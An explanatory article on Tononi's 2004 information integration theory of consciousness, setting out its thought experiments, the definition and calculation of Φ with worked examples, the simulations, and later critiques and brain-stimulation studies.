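# Tononi's 2004 information integration theory of consciousness (IIT 1.0)

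## The question the theory set out to answer

The information integration theory of consciousness is a scientific theory of what consciousness is and how to measure it. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist in the psychiatry department of the University of Wisconsin, proposed it in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), published that November in *BMC Neuroscience*. Its central claim is that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, and that a number, Φ (phi), measures this capacity. Tononi and his collaborators have since revised the theory several times under the name integrated information theory, or IIT, and the first version is now called IIT 1.0.

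Tononi uses "consciousness" to mean experience of any kind, which disappears when we fall into dreamless sleep and returns when we wake. He divides the subject into two problems. One is what determines how much consciousness a system has. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it barely affects experience. Consciousness depends instead on the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure densely connected to it. The cortex also stays highly active in dreamless sleep, when experience fades. So neither the number of neurons nor their level of activity can determine the quantity of consciousness.

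The other problem is what determines the kind of experience a system has. It is not obvious why activity in one part of the cortex contributes to seeing and activity in another part to hearing, or why colours look the way they do.

Tononi wants a theory for cases where nobody can find out about consciousness by asking. Newborn babies and animals cannot report what they feel, nor can patients with akinetic mutism, who lie awake with open eyes but barely respond. Whether someone could build a conscious artifact is a similar question. Neither of his problems is quite what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "hard problem", which is why physical processes come with any experience at all. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe IIT as tackling the hard problem backwards, from features of experience to the mechanisms that could underlie them.

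### The photodiode

The argument needs a measure of information, and Tononi uses the standard one. Information is the reduction of uncertainty when one of several possible outcomes occurs, and entropy, H, is its average amount:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has six, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. Loading the die lowers the entropy because the outcome becomes easier to guess. If a six comes up half the time and the other five faces are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.16 bits.

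In a thought experiment, a person facing a blank screen that switches on and off is told to say "light" or "dark". A photodiode, a simple light sensor, is next to the person and wired to beep when the screen is on. Both perform perfectly, but the person sees the light and the photodiode presumably sees nothing. What difference between them accounts for this?

Tononi answers that the difference between the photodiode and the person lies in how many alternatives each rules out. The photodiode has two states, so entering one generates 1 bit of information. The person has far more states. If the screen showed, at random, every frame of every film that has been or could be made, each frame would put the viewer in a different state. Seeing plain light therefore rules out darkness and also all of those other images, whether or not the viewer thinks of them. A blank field is as informative as a crowded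 street, since each is one outcome from the same enormous repertoire.

### The camera

A large repertoire of states is not enough for consciousness, and Tononi shows this with an idealised one-megapixel camera. Its sensor chip is a collection of one million photodiodes. If each has two states, the chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to 1,000,000 bits. It too would enter a different state for every possible film frame, yet he writes that nobody would believe the camera is conscious.

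The chip's photodiodes do not interact, so someone could cut the chip into a million separate pieces and the camera would perform exactly as before. The million-bit repertoire exists only for an observer who adds up a million one-bit devices.

Entropy alone cannot register this, because a chip of independent parts and a fully interacting system with equally many states can have the same H. Mutual information comes closer. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

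MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

H(AB) is the entropy of A and B together. Two coins tossed separately give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Two coins glued side by side, so that they always match, give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the camera chip is split into halves and every photodiode receives its own random light, the halves give 500,000 + 500,000 − 1,000,000 = 0 bits.

When a real camera is pointed at a face, neighbouring photodiodes agree more often than chance because similar light falls on them. Their mutual information is then above zero, even though nothing passes between them. The theory concerns dependence that arises from interactions inside the system, so Φ is based on a causal variant of mutual information.

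Unlike the chip, the brain suffers disastrous effects if the parts that support consciousness are disconnected from one another. Tononi argues that experience itself is also indivisible, since nobody can see colours apart from shapes, or experience the left half of the visual field independently of the right. Only surgery that cuts the connection between the hemispheres can separate the two halves, and he thinks this leaves two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire.

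Tononi also writes that consciousness has a characteristic scale in space and time, though his evidence at this stage is all about time. A sensory experience takes up to 100–200 milliseconds to form fully, and a single conscious moment lasts no longer than two or three seconds. As an experience forms, a person is first aware only that something has changed, then that the change is visual, then of motion and rough size, then of colour and shape, and finally of a recognisable object. Whatever integration underlies experience has to happen at about this speed.

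Tononi infers from these observations that a physical system can generate consciousness to the extent that it has a large repertoire of available states (differentiation) and does not decompose into causally independent parts (integration). Φ is his attempt to measure both with one number.

### From two properties to an identity

If the verdicts on the photodiode and the camera are correct, a tiny repertoire is not enough for consciousness, and neither is a huge repertoire without interaction. This suggests that differentiation and integration are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. A person also differs from both devices in many other ways, such as being alive, having memories and wanting things. Showing that the two properties suffice would require a system that had both but shared little else with a human being, and an independent reason to think it conscious. The thought experiments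 provide no such case.

Even the photodiode is a doubtful example of a system without consciousness. Tononi's argument opens with a photodiode that presumably sees nothing, but by the end of the paper he has concluded that consciousness comes in degrees and should exist, to some degree, in most natural and artificial systems. In later versions of the theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, a photodiode that is not part of some larger conscious system is the simplest possible example of consciousness. A defender can reasonably reply that the photodiode and a person differ only in degree, but the argument then loses one of its two clear cases of absent consciousness.

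There is also a gap between the description of experience and the description of the system. The theory uses "integration" both for the unity of experience, such as seeing a visual scene as a whole, and for the influence of neurons on one another. Moving from the first to the second requires the premise that unity in experience must correspond to causal interdependence in whatever underlies it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for later versions of the theory, which state their claims about experience as axioms and their claims about physical systems as postulates. The axioms do not logically imply the postulates, and Tononi held in 2015 that the step between them is an inference to the best explanation.

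Tononi's largest step is to claim that experience and the capacity to integrate information are "one and the same thing", which he counts as a fundamental quantity like mass, charge and energy. The identity claim is stronger than saying that the capacity is necessary and sufficient for experience. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys and vice versa, having a heart would still be a different property from having kidneys.

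The best case for identifying consciousness with integrated information resembles the case for identifying the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Physicists accepted that identity because it explained why the two always go together and because one quantity is simpler than two, not because they deduced it from thought experiments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument for IIT similarly, as an appeal to explanatory fit and parsimony. If integrated information rose and fell with consciousness in every case anyone could check, an identity would explain why, while a mere correlation would not.

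Proponents also give a reason for starting from experience. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, accept that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools of research, but reject the assumption that science can and should account only for objective properties. If they are right, differentiation and integration are better candidates for what consciousness is than an arbitrary correlate would be, because these properties come from a description of experience, which is what the theory has to explain.

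Tononi rests the theory's validity on its ability to account coherently for some basic observations about experience and some puzzling facts about the brain. But one can accept all of those facts without accepting that experience is identical to the capacity to integrate information. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere, from a "weak" IIT, which treats such quantities as explanatory correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings. Data from human brains are compatible with both. Tononi concludes that any physical system, whatever its material, has experience to the extent that it integrates information. That conclusion is about all systems, and a correlation found in people is not enough to establish it.

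Other critics hold that the identity is false. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a differentiated network achieves global information transfer, not consciousness. They say that equating the two means attributing consciousness to large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, replied that the critics had misrepresented the theory, that it allows only select physical substrates to support consciousness, and that its account of experience has nothing to do with "information transfer".

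That reply defends the revised theory. It would be harder to make for the 2004 version, where Tononi himself describes Φ as an amount of information that "can be exchanged" between the parts of a system. The list of power grids and circuit boards does not refute him, since anyone who accepts the identity on explanatory grounds can also accept that the grids are conscious. But it does show that the argument uses intuition unevenly. The argument relied on everyone's conviction that a camera is not conscious, and most people will say the same about a power grid. If their conviction about the camera counts as evidence, a defender needs a reason to discount their conviction about the grid.

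### Where the measure came from

Tononi had been working on the combination of differentiation and integration for at least a decade. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, introduced a quantity called neural complexity to describe brains whose local areas are specialised and yet act together. It builds on bipartitions, which are divisions of a system into two parts. For a system X of n elements:

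C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, summed over k from 1 to n/2

Xₖ stands for a subset of k elements and X − Xₖ for the remaining elements. The angle brackets indicate an average over all subsets of size k. Neural complexity is zero when the elements are fully independent, low when they are fully dependent, and high when specialisation and integration coexist. In their simulations of cortical areas, the three found high values for connection patterns typical of the cortex, such as dense local groups of neurons with many reciprocal links.

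An example with four coins shows how the formula behaves and where it falls short as a test of unity. If the coins are tossed separately, they score 0. If they are glued together so that all four always match, they score 2 bits, with an average of 1 bit from the splits of one coin against three and 1 bit from the splits of two against two. If they are instead glued into two separate pairs, the one-against-three splits still average 1 bit. Of the three ways to split the coins two against two, two cut through both glued pairs and give 2 bits each, and the third separates the pairs and gives 0, for an average of about 1.33 bits. The total is about 2.33 bits. The system made of two unrelated halves therefore scores higher than the one that holds together, because the average hides the split across which the halves share no information.

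Tononi and Edelman (1998) applied this line of work to consciousness in *Consciousness and complexity*. They proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, which holds that every experience is both integrated and differentiated and that the activity of its neural basis should be too. Barrett and colleagues point out that this offered an explanatory link between brain and experience but did not specify a sufficient condition for consciousness.

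Φ first appeared in December 2003, in Tononi and Sporns's *Measuring information integration*. The paper replaced the average with a minimum, so the weakest division of a system determines its score, and a system made of two unrelated halves scores zero. Tononi and Sporns concluded that the thalamocortical system is well suited to integrating information and the cerebellum is not, "with significant functional consequences". In the abstract, they presented this as a finding about networks and did not use the word "consciousness". Eleven months later, in the same journal, Tononi kept the measure and claimed that it measures consciousness.

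## How Φ is defined and calculated

Φ is a property of a set of elements and depends on how they are connected. Tononi suggests thinking of an element as a group of neurons that share inputs and outputs, such as a minicolumn (a narrow vertical column of neurons in the cortex). Each element has several possible activity states, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. He also imagines the system cut off from outside input, much as the brain is during a dream.

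To calculate Φ for a set, one splits it into two parts, measures how much each part can affect the other, and repeats this for every possible split to find the one where these effects are weakest. Repeating the calculation for every subset of the system identifies which sets the theory counts as subjects of experience.

### Effective information

Take a set S and divide it into parts A and B. Replace the outputs of A's elements with independent random noise, so that every combination of outputs is equally likely, and record how B responds. The effective information from A to B is the mutual information between the noise and the response:

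EI(A→B) = MI(Aᴴᵐᵃˣ; B)

The superscript means that A's outputs have maximum entropy.

One reason for the noise is that ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether A drives B, B drives A, or something else drives both. B cannot influence a random source, and independent sources have no common cause, so anything B shares with the noise must be an effect of A. The effective information between the camera's photodiodes is therefore zero, even when their states are correlated.

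Because of the noise, effective information also includes effects that A could have on B but never has in normal activity. For example, suppose two elements are each either on or off, and each copies the other's state at every time step. If both are off at the start, they stay off, and someone who only watched them would record no entropy and no mutual information. But if the first element's output is random, the second copies it one step later, which gives 1 bit of effective information.

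Φ therefore measures a system's capacity to integrate information, regardless of its current activity. Tononi accordingly calls consciousness a property "of a system, not of a state". He predicts that a brain with no active neurons would be conscious if its neurons were ready to respond in differentiated ways, though perhaps only conscious that nothing was going on. He also predicts that a brain would be unconscious if an experimenter blocked the interactions between its neurons and forced them to fire exactly like those of a conscious person.

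Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, contrast this with William James's view that consciousness is a process, and propose measures based on a system's actual behaviour. They also point out that measuring the first Φ requires repeated, reversible interference with arbitrary parts of the system, which is infeasible for any non-trivial system outside simulations.

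Effective information from A to B, EI(A→B), is high when different outputs from A produce different responses in B. A strong effect does not guarantee a high value. If B responds in the same way to every output from A, EI(A→B) is zero. If three elements all copy the same binary element, they receive only 1 bit in total. EI(A→B) cannot exceed the maximum entropy of either part.

The two directions usually give different values, and Tononi adds them:

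EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Because this is a sum, influence in one direction is enough to make it positive.

### The weakest link

If some bipartition has an EI(A⇄B) of zero, the set consists of at least two causally independent parts and its Φ is zero. Otherwise, Tononi looks for the set's informational "weakest link". He does not simply choose the bipartition with the lowest effective information. He first divides each value by the maximum entropy of the smaller part, or more exactly by

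min{Hmax(A), Hmax(B)}

The bipartition with the lowest ratio is the minimum information bipartition, or MIB. Φ is the effective information across the MIB before the division:

Φ(S) = EI(A⇄B) across the MIB of S

The ratio is used only to select the bipartition, and Φ is the effective information across it. Suppose that in a set of four binary elements, the lowest effective information is 2 bits among bipartitions that separate one element from the rest, and 3 bits among those that split the set into pairs. A single binary element has a maximum entropy of 1 bit and a pair has 2 bits, so the ratios are 2 and 1.5. The MIB is therefore the split into pairs, and Φ is 3 bits, even though another bipartition has an effective information of only 2 bits.

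The division corrects for size, since a small part cannot exchange much information with anything. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a comparison of several versions of the measure, explains that this prevents a bias towards unbalanced bipartitions. Barrett and Seth make the same point about a later version of Φ, which would be trivially small for most systems if the minimum usually fell on a split between one element and the rest.

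The bias appears in a system of ten elements in which each sends a separate bit to each of the other nine. Cutting off one element severs nine connections in each direction, for 18 bits, while cutting the system in half severs 25 in each direction, for 50 bits. Without normalization, the "weakest link" would be the boundary around a single element, because one element has fewer connections than five. After normalization, the values are 18/9 = 2 and 50/45 ≈ 1.11, so the MIB is the cut into halves and Φ is 50 bits. Tononi notes that, other things being equal, the MIB will usually cut a system in half.

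The division has the awkward effect that Φ can fall when two parts of a set become able to affect each other more. Suppose that effective information is 1.4 bits between one of four binary elements and the other three, and 2.7 bits between the two halves of the set. The ratios are 1.4 and 1.35, so Φ is 2.7 bits. If a change in the wiring raises only the second value, to 2.9 bits, the ratio for the halves becomes 1.45. The MIB then separates the single element from the rest, and Φ drops to 1.4 bits. By the theory's measure, the set now has about half as much consciousness as before.

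### Two pairs and a ring

Two small systems illustrate the whole procedure. Each system has four binary elements, and each element copies another element's state after one time step. Effective information here is calculated between the random outputs at one step and the states at the next.

In the first system, elements 1 and 2 copy each other, and so do 3 and 4. In the second, the elements form a one-way ring (1→2→3→4→1). Four elements have seven bipartitions, and the four that cut off a single element all give the same result.

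| Bipartition | Smaller part's maximum entropy | Two pairs: EI | Two pairs: ratio | Ring: EI | Ring: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element / other three | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 | 2 bits | 2 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 1 |
| {1,4} / {2,3} | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 | 2 bits | 1 |
| {1,3} / {2,4} | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 | 4 bits | 2 |

No connections cross the cut between the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, so the four elements together have a Φ of 0. Each pair has only one bipartition, with 1 bit in each direction, so its Φ is 2 bits.

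Every cut of the ring has nonzero effective information. Cutting it into adjacent halves severs two connections, one in each direction, and gives 2 bits and a ratio of 1. The two possible cuts of this kind tie as the MIB, so the ring's Φ is 2 bits, the same as for a single pair. Making the ring longer does not raise Φ, because even a ring of a hundred elements can be halved by severing two connections.

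### Complexes

The calculation so far applies to a given set of elements. To select the sets, Tononi calculates Φ for every subset of at least two elements, up to the whole system, and discards any subset that is part of a larger one with higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are the complexes, and the one with the highest Φ is the main complex. Tononi calls complexes the "subjects" of experience. An element outside a complex contributes nothing to that complex's experience, even if the two exchange signals.

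In the two-pair system, the complexes are {1,2} and {3,4}, each with a Φ of 2 bits. In the ring, neighbouring elements such as {1,2} have a Φ of 1 bit because influence runs only one way between them. The whole ring has a Φ of 2 bits, so it is the only complex.

Complexes can overlap. Suppose a third element is added to the pair 1↔2, and it copies element 2 but affects nothing. The pair still has a Φ of 2 bits. The set {1,2,3} has a Φ of 1 bit, since its weakest link is the single connection to element 3. The pair is the main complex, but {1,2,3} is also a complex because it isn't part of a larger set with a higher Φ. Elements 1 and 2 therefore belong to two subjects of experience at once. In Tononi's terms, element 2 is a "port-out" of the pair, an element through which a complex affects things outside it. A "port-in" is an element through which outside elements affect the complex.

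The definition leaves ties between a set and its subsets unresolved. In the same example, {2,3} and {1,2,3} both have a Φ of 1 bit. Read literally, the definition makes {2,3} a complex too, because the larger set's Φ is not higher. Tononi presumably favours the larger set in such cases, since he describes a one-way chain of four elements as a single complex even though each connected pair within it has the same Φ as the chain.

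### The model behind the published numbers

The networks in Tononi's figures are not made of binary elements. He uses a linear Gaussian model, in which activity varies continuously and each element's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise:

X = X·CON(X) + cR

X is the list of activities, CON(X) is the matrix of connection weights, R is independent Gaussian noise, and c is the size of the noise. Tononi scales the weights so that the inputs to each element sum to 0.5 in absolute value, which lets him compare networks with different wiring.

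The model's advantage is that its entropies have an exact formula. From the weights, Tononi derives a covariance matrix, COV, which records how strongly the elements vary together. The entropy of a part A with n elements is then

H(A) = ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ |COV(A)|]

where the vertical bars stand for the determinant. To find EI(A→B), he removes all connections within A and into A. He gives A's elements noise of size cp = 1 and all other elements noise of size ci = 0.00001, a setting he chose to emphasise the role of the connections and minimise that of the noise.

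That setting largely determines the numbers. Consider one connection of weight w = 0.5. The receiving element's variance is w²cp² from the sender plus ci² from its own noise, so the effective information is

EI = ½ ln(1 + (w·cp/ci)²) ≈ 10.8

This is in natural units, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. In bits it is 15.6.

Tononi reports a Φ of "10 bits" for the four-element chain, whose MIB cuts just one such connection. That figure is much closer to 10.8 (the value in nats) than to 15.6 (the value in bits), which suggests that the paper's values for these networks are in nats and that the label "bits" is a mistake.

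More seriously, the value has no upper limit. Each time ci becomes ten times smaller, the connection gains another 3.3 bits. With ci = 1, the same connection would carry only about 0.16 bits. The value grows because a continuous signal can take infinitely many levels, and a receiver with less noise can distinguish more of them. A result of 10 bits therefore depends on the choice of noise as much as on the network, and only comparisons between networks at the same noise setting are informative.

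Even in those comparisons, Φ depends only weakly on the strength of connections. If a connection's weight falls a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 0.005, it still provides 6.2 of its original 10.8 natural units. At Tononi's setting, Φ mostly reflects how many independent routes cross the MIB.

Researchers have also criticized the covariance calculation. The model's equation has the same X on both sides and does not specify how long a signal takes to travel. Barnett and Buckley (2009), in *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, aim to resolve problems caused by an ambiguity in the model. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, state that the covariance calculation in the 1994 work on neural complexity is wrong if activity is updated in discrete steps. They consider the discrete version too unrealistic to be worth repairing and use a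 continuous-time model, in which neural complexity behaves quite differently. Hadley, McGranaghan and colleagues (2012), in *A new measure based on degree distribution that links information theory*, report that the software Tononi's laboratory released for calculating Φ contains the same error.

The error can be large. In the continuous-time model with the same noise settings, the single connection above gives at most half a bit, however small ci is. The receiver's current state reflects an average of the sender's recent past, so it gives only partial information about the sender's current state.

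This casts doubt on the simulations, but does not affect the definitions of effective information, the MIB or Φ, or the results for the binary pairs and the ring. Hadley and colleagues generated thousands of random networks and found that the original Φ, calculated with the faulty software, peaked when networks had an intermediate number of connections, while a later measure by Barrett and Seth seemed to peak in very sparse networks. But the two measures are also defined differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the error.

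### The cost of the search and the choice of scale

Finding the complexes of a system with n elements means checking every bipartition of every subset. The total number of bipartitions is

(3ⁿ + 1)/2 − 2ⁿ

Calculating Φ for every subset of a system means checking 25 bipartitions for four elements and 3,025 for eight, the size of a network that Tononi and Sporns searched exhaustively in 2003. For 24 elements, the number is about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A computer that checked a million bipartitions per second would need about 39 hours, and each further element would roughly triple the time. Tononi concedes that measuring Φ accurately in infants, animals or patients will not be easy, and expects researchers to rely on approximations and informed guesses.

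The search also requires choosing what the elements are and how long to wait for their effects. Tononi uses the combination of spatial and temporal scales that gives the highest Φ. He expects minicolumns to give higher values than individual neurons, despite being fewer, because neurons firing in synchrony affect the rest of the brain more than scattered ones do. Elements the size of whole brain areas would give extremely low values.

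Φ depends on the time interval over which it is measured. A tenth of a millisecond after half of the brain is stimulated, the other half is still unaffected, so Φ is zero. After about 100 milliseconds, different stimuli have had time to produce different effects. Much longer intervals do not increase Φ, because the brain settles into states that depend less and less on the stimulation. Tononi expects Φ to peak at an interval of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which fits the time an experience takes to form.

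The rule does not always select one scale. Suppose someone injects random outputs into the four-element ring once and reads the states after two time steps instead of one. Each element's signal has reached the opposite element, so 1 and 3 affect each other, as do 2 and 4, but neither pair affects the other. The whole ring has a Φ of 0, and each pair is a complex with a Φ of 2 bits. The ring also has a Φ of 2 bits at one time step, so maximising Φ cannot determine whether the system contains one subject of experience or two.

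## What the theory said about experience and the brain

### Qualia space

Φ is a single number, so it cannot show whether a complex sees colours or hears music. To explain the kind of experience a system has, Tononi starts with the effects of brain damage. People who lose certain cortical areas can no longer see, remember, imagine or dream in colour. But people whose retinas fail in adulthood still have vivid visual images and dreams. The quality of experience therefore seems to depend on how those cortical areas are organised, not on the signals from the eye.

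Tononi proposes that the quality of consciousness depends on the effective information among the parts of a complex. These values form the effective information matrix, which defines an abstract "qualia space" with one axis for each element. In his simplified picture, the matrix sets the angles between the axes. The elements' current activity gives the coordinates of a point in this space, and each point is a particular experience, such as a pure sensation of blue or the sight of a busy street.

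He illustrates this with two systems of four elements. In the "divergent" system, element 1 sends equal connections to elements 2, 3 and 4. In the chain, 1 connects to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. Both have a Φ of 10 in his linear Gaussian model. Binary elements that copy their input after one time step reproduce the pattern of his tables, with a Φ of 1 bit for each system:

| Bipartition A / B | Divergent: A→B | Divergent: B→A | Chain: A→B | Chain: B→A |
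|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} / {2,3,4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} / {1,3,4} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} / {1,2,4} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {4} / {1,2,3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} / {2,4} | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,4} / {2,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the divergent system's entries are zero, compared with three of the chain's fourteen. In the chain, the entry from {1,3} to {2,4} is twice as large as any other because two connections cross that cut in the same direction. The two systems therefore have different qualia spaces, although they have equal amounts of consciousness. Tononi holds that they would have different experiences if only element 2 were active in each.

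In the theory, inactive elements also affect experience. If a surgeon removed the neurons that contribute to seeing red, blue would look like some less differentiated colour, even though those neurons had been silent while the person saw blue. If the surgeon then removed all but the blue-selective neurons, those neurons would distinguish blue from other colours much as a photodiode does.

The theory makes some testable predictions. Red and blue seem more like each other than like the sound of a trumpet, so effective information should be higher between groups of visual neurons than between visual and auditory groups. Rewiring the connections inside the main complex should also change what a person experiences when an experimenter directly stimulates the blue-selective neurons, while rewiring the pathways from the eye should not change it.

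The theory doesn't explain why a given structure feels the way it does. If someone had the full table for a bat and found that the part for echolocation closely resembled the part for human vision, they would have reason to think that echolocation is like seeing, but only because humans already know what seeing is like. Tononi predicts that cortical areas organised as maps and areas organised by "winner takes all" competition contribute different kinds of experience, but he does not derive which kind goes with which. In a note he writes that an experience, its meaning and the underlying informational relationships "end up being one and the same thing", but this states an identity without explaining it. He also concedes that nobody can map the differences between the senses onto qualia space until its structure is much better understood.

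The divergent system raises a further difficulty because elements 2, 3 and 4 have exactly the same relationships to the rest of the system, so swapping their labels leaves the table unchanged. If relationships alone determine quality, the experience should feel the same whether only element 2 or only element 3 is active. But these two states are different points in qualia space, and Tononi treats different points as different experiences. A real brain is unlikely to be so symmetrical, so this is mainly a problem for the claim that relationships are sufficient to determine quality.

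### Small networks with brain-like wiring

Tononi tests the quantitative side of the theory with simulations in the same linear Gaussian model, so only comparisons between the values are informative.

The highest Φ, 74, comes from a network of eight elements whose connections Tononi optimised for Φ. Each element is specialised because it connects to a different set of others, and the network is integrated because every element can reach all the others. When he spreads the same amount of connectivity evenly, Φ falls to 20. When he divides it among four separate modules, he gets four complexes with a Φ of 20 each.

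A single connection in the model carries about 10 units, so a Φ of 20 corresponds to one independent route in each direction. In the evenly wired network, every element in one half receives the same sum of the other half's outputs, so sixteen connections carry little more than one would. A Φ of 74 is close to the value for four independent routes in each direction, the maximum for eight elements split into two equal halves.

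Tononi and Sporns had shown the same trade-off in 2003 by fixing the total connection weight of an eight-element network and varying how widely each element's connections spread. At the narrowest setting, the elements were causally independent and Φ was zero. Φ peaked at intermediate settings, where the elements interacted in varied ways, and was low again when the wiring was uniform. They also joined two optimised networks through one-to-one reciprocal connections. Tononi cites such simulations as evidence that small complexes can combine into a large one with high Φ.

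The 2004 paper then applies the method to wiring that resembles particular parts of the brain:

| Model | Highest Φ | Φ of a larger complex |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum: three modules of eight elements | 20 in each module | 5 |
| Main complex plus one "reticular" element | 61 | 10 |
| Main complex plus input pathways | 61 | 10 |
| Main complex plus output pathways | 61 | 10 |
| Main complex plus loops that leave and re-enter it | 63 | 10 |

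The first model reflects evidence that patches of the cerebellum tend to activate independently. Such modules do not form a large complex with high Φ, no matter how many there are. Tononi uses this to explain why the cerebellum contributes so little to experience.

The model's reticular element represents a region of the brainstem that keeps the cortex ready to respond. Damage there can cause coma, but Tononi thinks the region works more like an external switch than part of the conscious system. The element sends signals to the whole main complex, yet including it lowers Φ from 61 to 10 because the weakest link is then the one-way route from that element.

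This result depends on there being no strong return connection. Isolating the reticular element cuts about 10 units for one element, while halving the main complex cuts 61 units for four elements, or about 15 per element. A strong return connection would raise the 10 units to about 20. The minimum information bipartition would then run through the main complex, and the reticular element would probably become part of that complex.

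The input pathways account for the role of the retina, whose activity changes drastically during blinks and eye movements while vision stays stable. People also do not notice the blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The output pathways account for locked-in patients, who are fully conscious although they can move little more than their eyes. The loops represent circuits through structures deep in the brain, such as the basal ganglia. Tononi suggests that practice transfers parts of a task from the main complex to such loops, which would explain why people become less aware of the details of a skill as they master it.

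He also models surgery that separates the hemispheres. Two groups of eight elements, joined by reciprocal connections, form a main complex with a Φ of 72. Cutting the connections leaves two complexes with a Φ of 61 each. This fits the observation that after the operation the hemisphere controlling language seems little impaired and the other also appears conscious. By this measure, each hemisphere keeps about 85% of their combined consciousness. Oddly, the intact sixteen-element system has a slightly lower Φ than the optimised network of eight.

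In a final model, a "supramodal" group of four elements connects to a "visual" group and an "auditory" group of the same size. All twelve elements form a main complex with a Φ of 61. Deactivating the auditory group removes it from the complex, but Φ falls only to 57. Tononi suggests something similar may happen when a person concentrates entirely on vision. The boundary of the main complex, and with it the qualia space, could change while the amount of consciousness stays almost the same.

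### Several subjects in one brain

Complexes can overlap, so the larger sets in the table are complexes too, despite their low Φ. According to the theory, a brain therefore contains several overlapping subjects of experience. One is the main complex. Another, with a much lower level of consciousness, might consist of the main complex and the pathways from the eyes. So Tononi's claim that the retina does not contribute to experience can only be true of the main complex's experience.

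In patients with separated hemispheres, Tononi says, shared input from below the cortex still joins the two hemispheres into a large complex with low Φ. The hemispheres therefore remain one entity in a sense, though they share minimal information. He doesn't say what it would be like to be that entity. The question doesn't arise in the later version of the theory presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which excludes such sets. In its example of a network of connected modules, only the modules count as complexes.

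### How much the simulations prove

The simulations show that Φ can distinguish a cortex-like network from a cerebellum-like one without relying on the number of neurons, which many simpler measures would fail to do. But the largest of these networks has only about two dozen elements, and Tononi chose their wiring to resemble brain regions whose role in consciousness he already knew. The cerebellum-like network, for example, had three modules with almost no connections between them, so its Φ as a whole was bound to be low.

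Much of the activity in the cortex itself is unconscious, and Tononi attributes this to circuits outside the main complex. The theory could be most informative here, but it is least definite, because he cannot say which circuits these are or whether the primary sensory areas belong to the complex. Without an independent way to find the complex's boundary, one could place any group of neurons outside it after discovering that their activity is unconscious.

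Nobody had measured the Φ of a brain to settle such questions. Tagliazucchi, Behrens and Laufs (2013), in *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness*, explain why functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the whole brain, could not measure it. A scan contains far too many points for researchers to check every bipartition, and its resolution of about a millimetre and a second may not be the scale at which Φ peaks.

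Their own group had used a simpler measure of how cleanly the network of correlated brain activity separates into modules. This modularity increased in the deeper stages of sleep, but not in the lightest stage. The result fits the theory's prediction that integration breaks down in deep sleep, but Tagliazucchi and colleagues call such evidence indirect because changes in correlation do not establish changes in causal influence.

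### Stimulating the brain

The cortex stays active in dreamless sleep, but about once per second nearly all of its neurons fall silent together and become harder to activate. Tononi predicted that this would reduce consciousness by making the cortex less ready to respond. He also predicted that consciousness would decrease if the cortex responded in the same way to every stimulus, as it did in computer simulations he had made with Sean Hill.

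Tononi mentions that researchers were already testing the first idea with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse activates a patch of cortex through the skull. Electrodes on the scalp record the response as an electroencephalogram (EEG). This method matches the theory more closely than passive recording does, because effective information also concerns what happens when someone intervenes in a system.

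In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, published in September 2005, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues reported stimulating the premotor cortex, which is involved in preparing movements, in six healthy people. During quiet wakefulness, the stimulated site responded after about 15 milliseconds, and waves of activity followed in connected areas several centimetres away. During non-REM sleep, the stages without rapid eye movements, the initial response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

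The spread of a response shows integration but not differentiation. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, combined the two in the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. They recorded the first 300 milliseconds after a pulse, estimated which parts of the cortex were significantly active at each moment, and wrote the result as a grid of ones and zeros. They then applied a compression method:

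PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns needed to describe the grid, L is the number of entries, and H is the entropy of the mix of ones and zeros. Dividing by H largely keeps a response from scoring high merely because it is more extensive. PCI is low for a local response, because little of the grid is active, and for a widespread but uniform one, because the grid is easy to compress.

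In one participant, a pulse during wakefulness gave a PCI of 0.51, and the same pulse during non-REM sleep produced a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep activated many regions, which stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds, but the PCI was still only 0.23.

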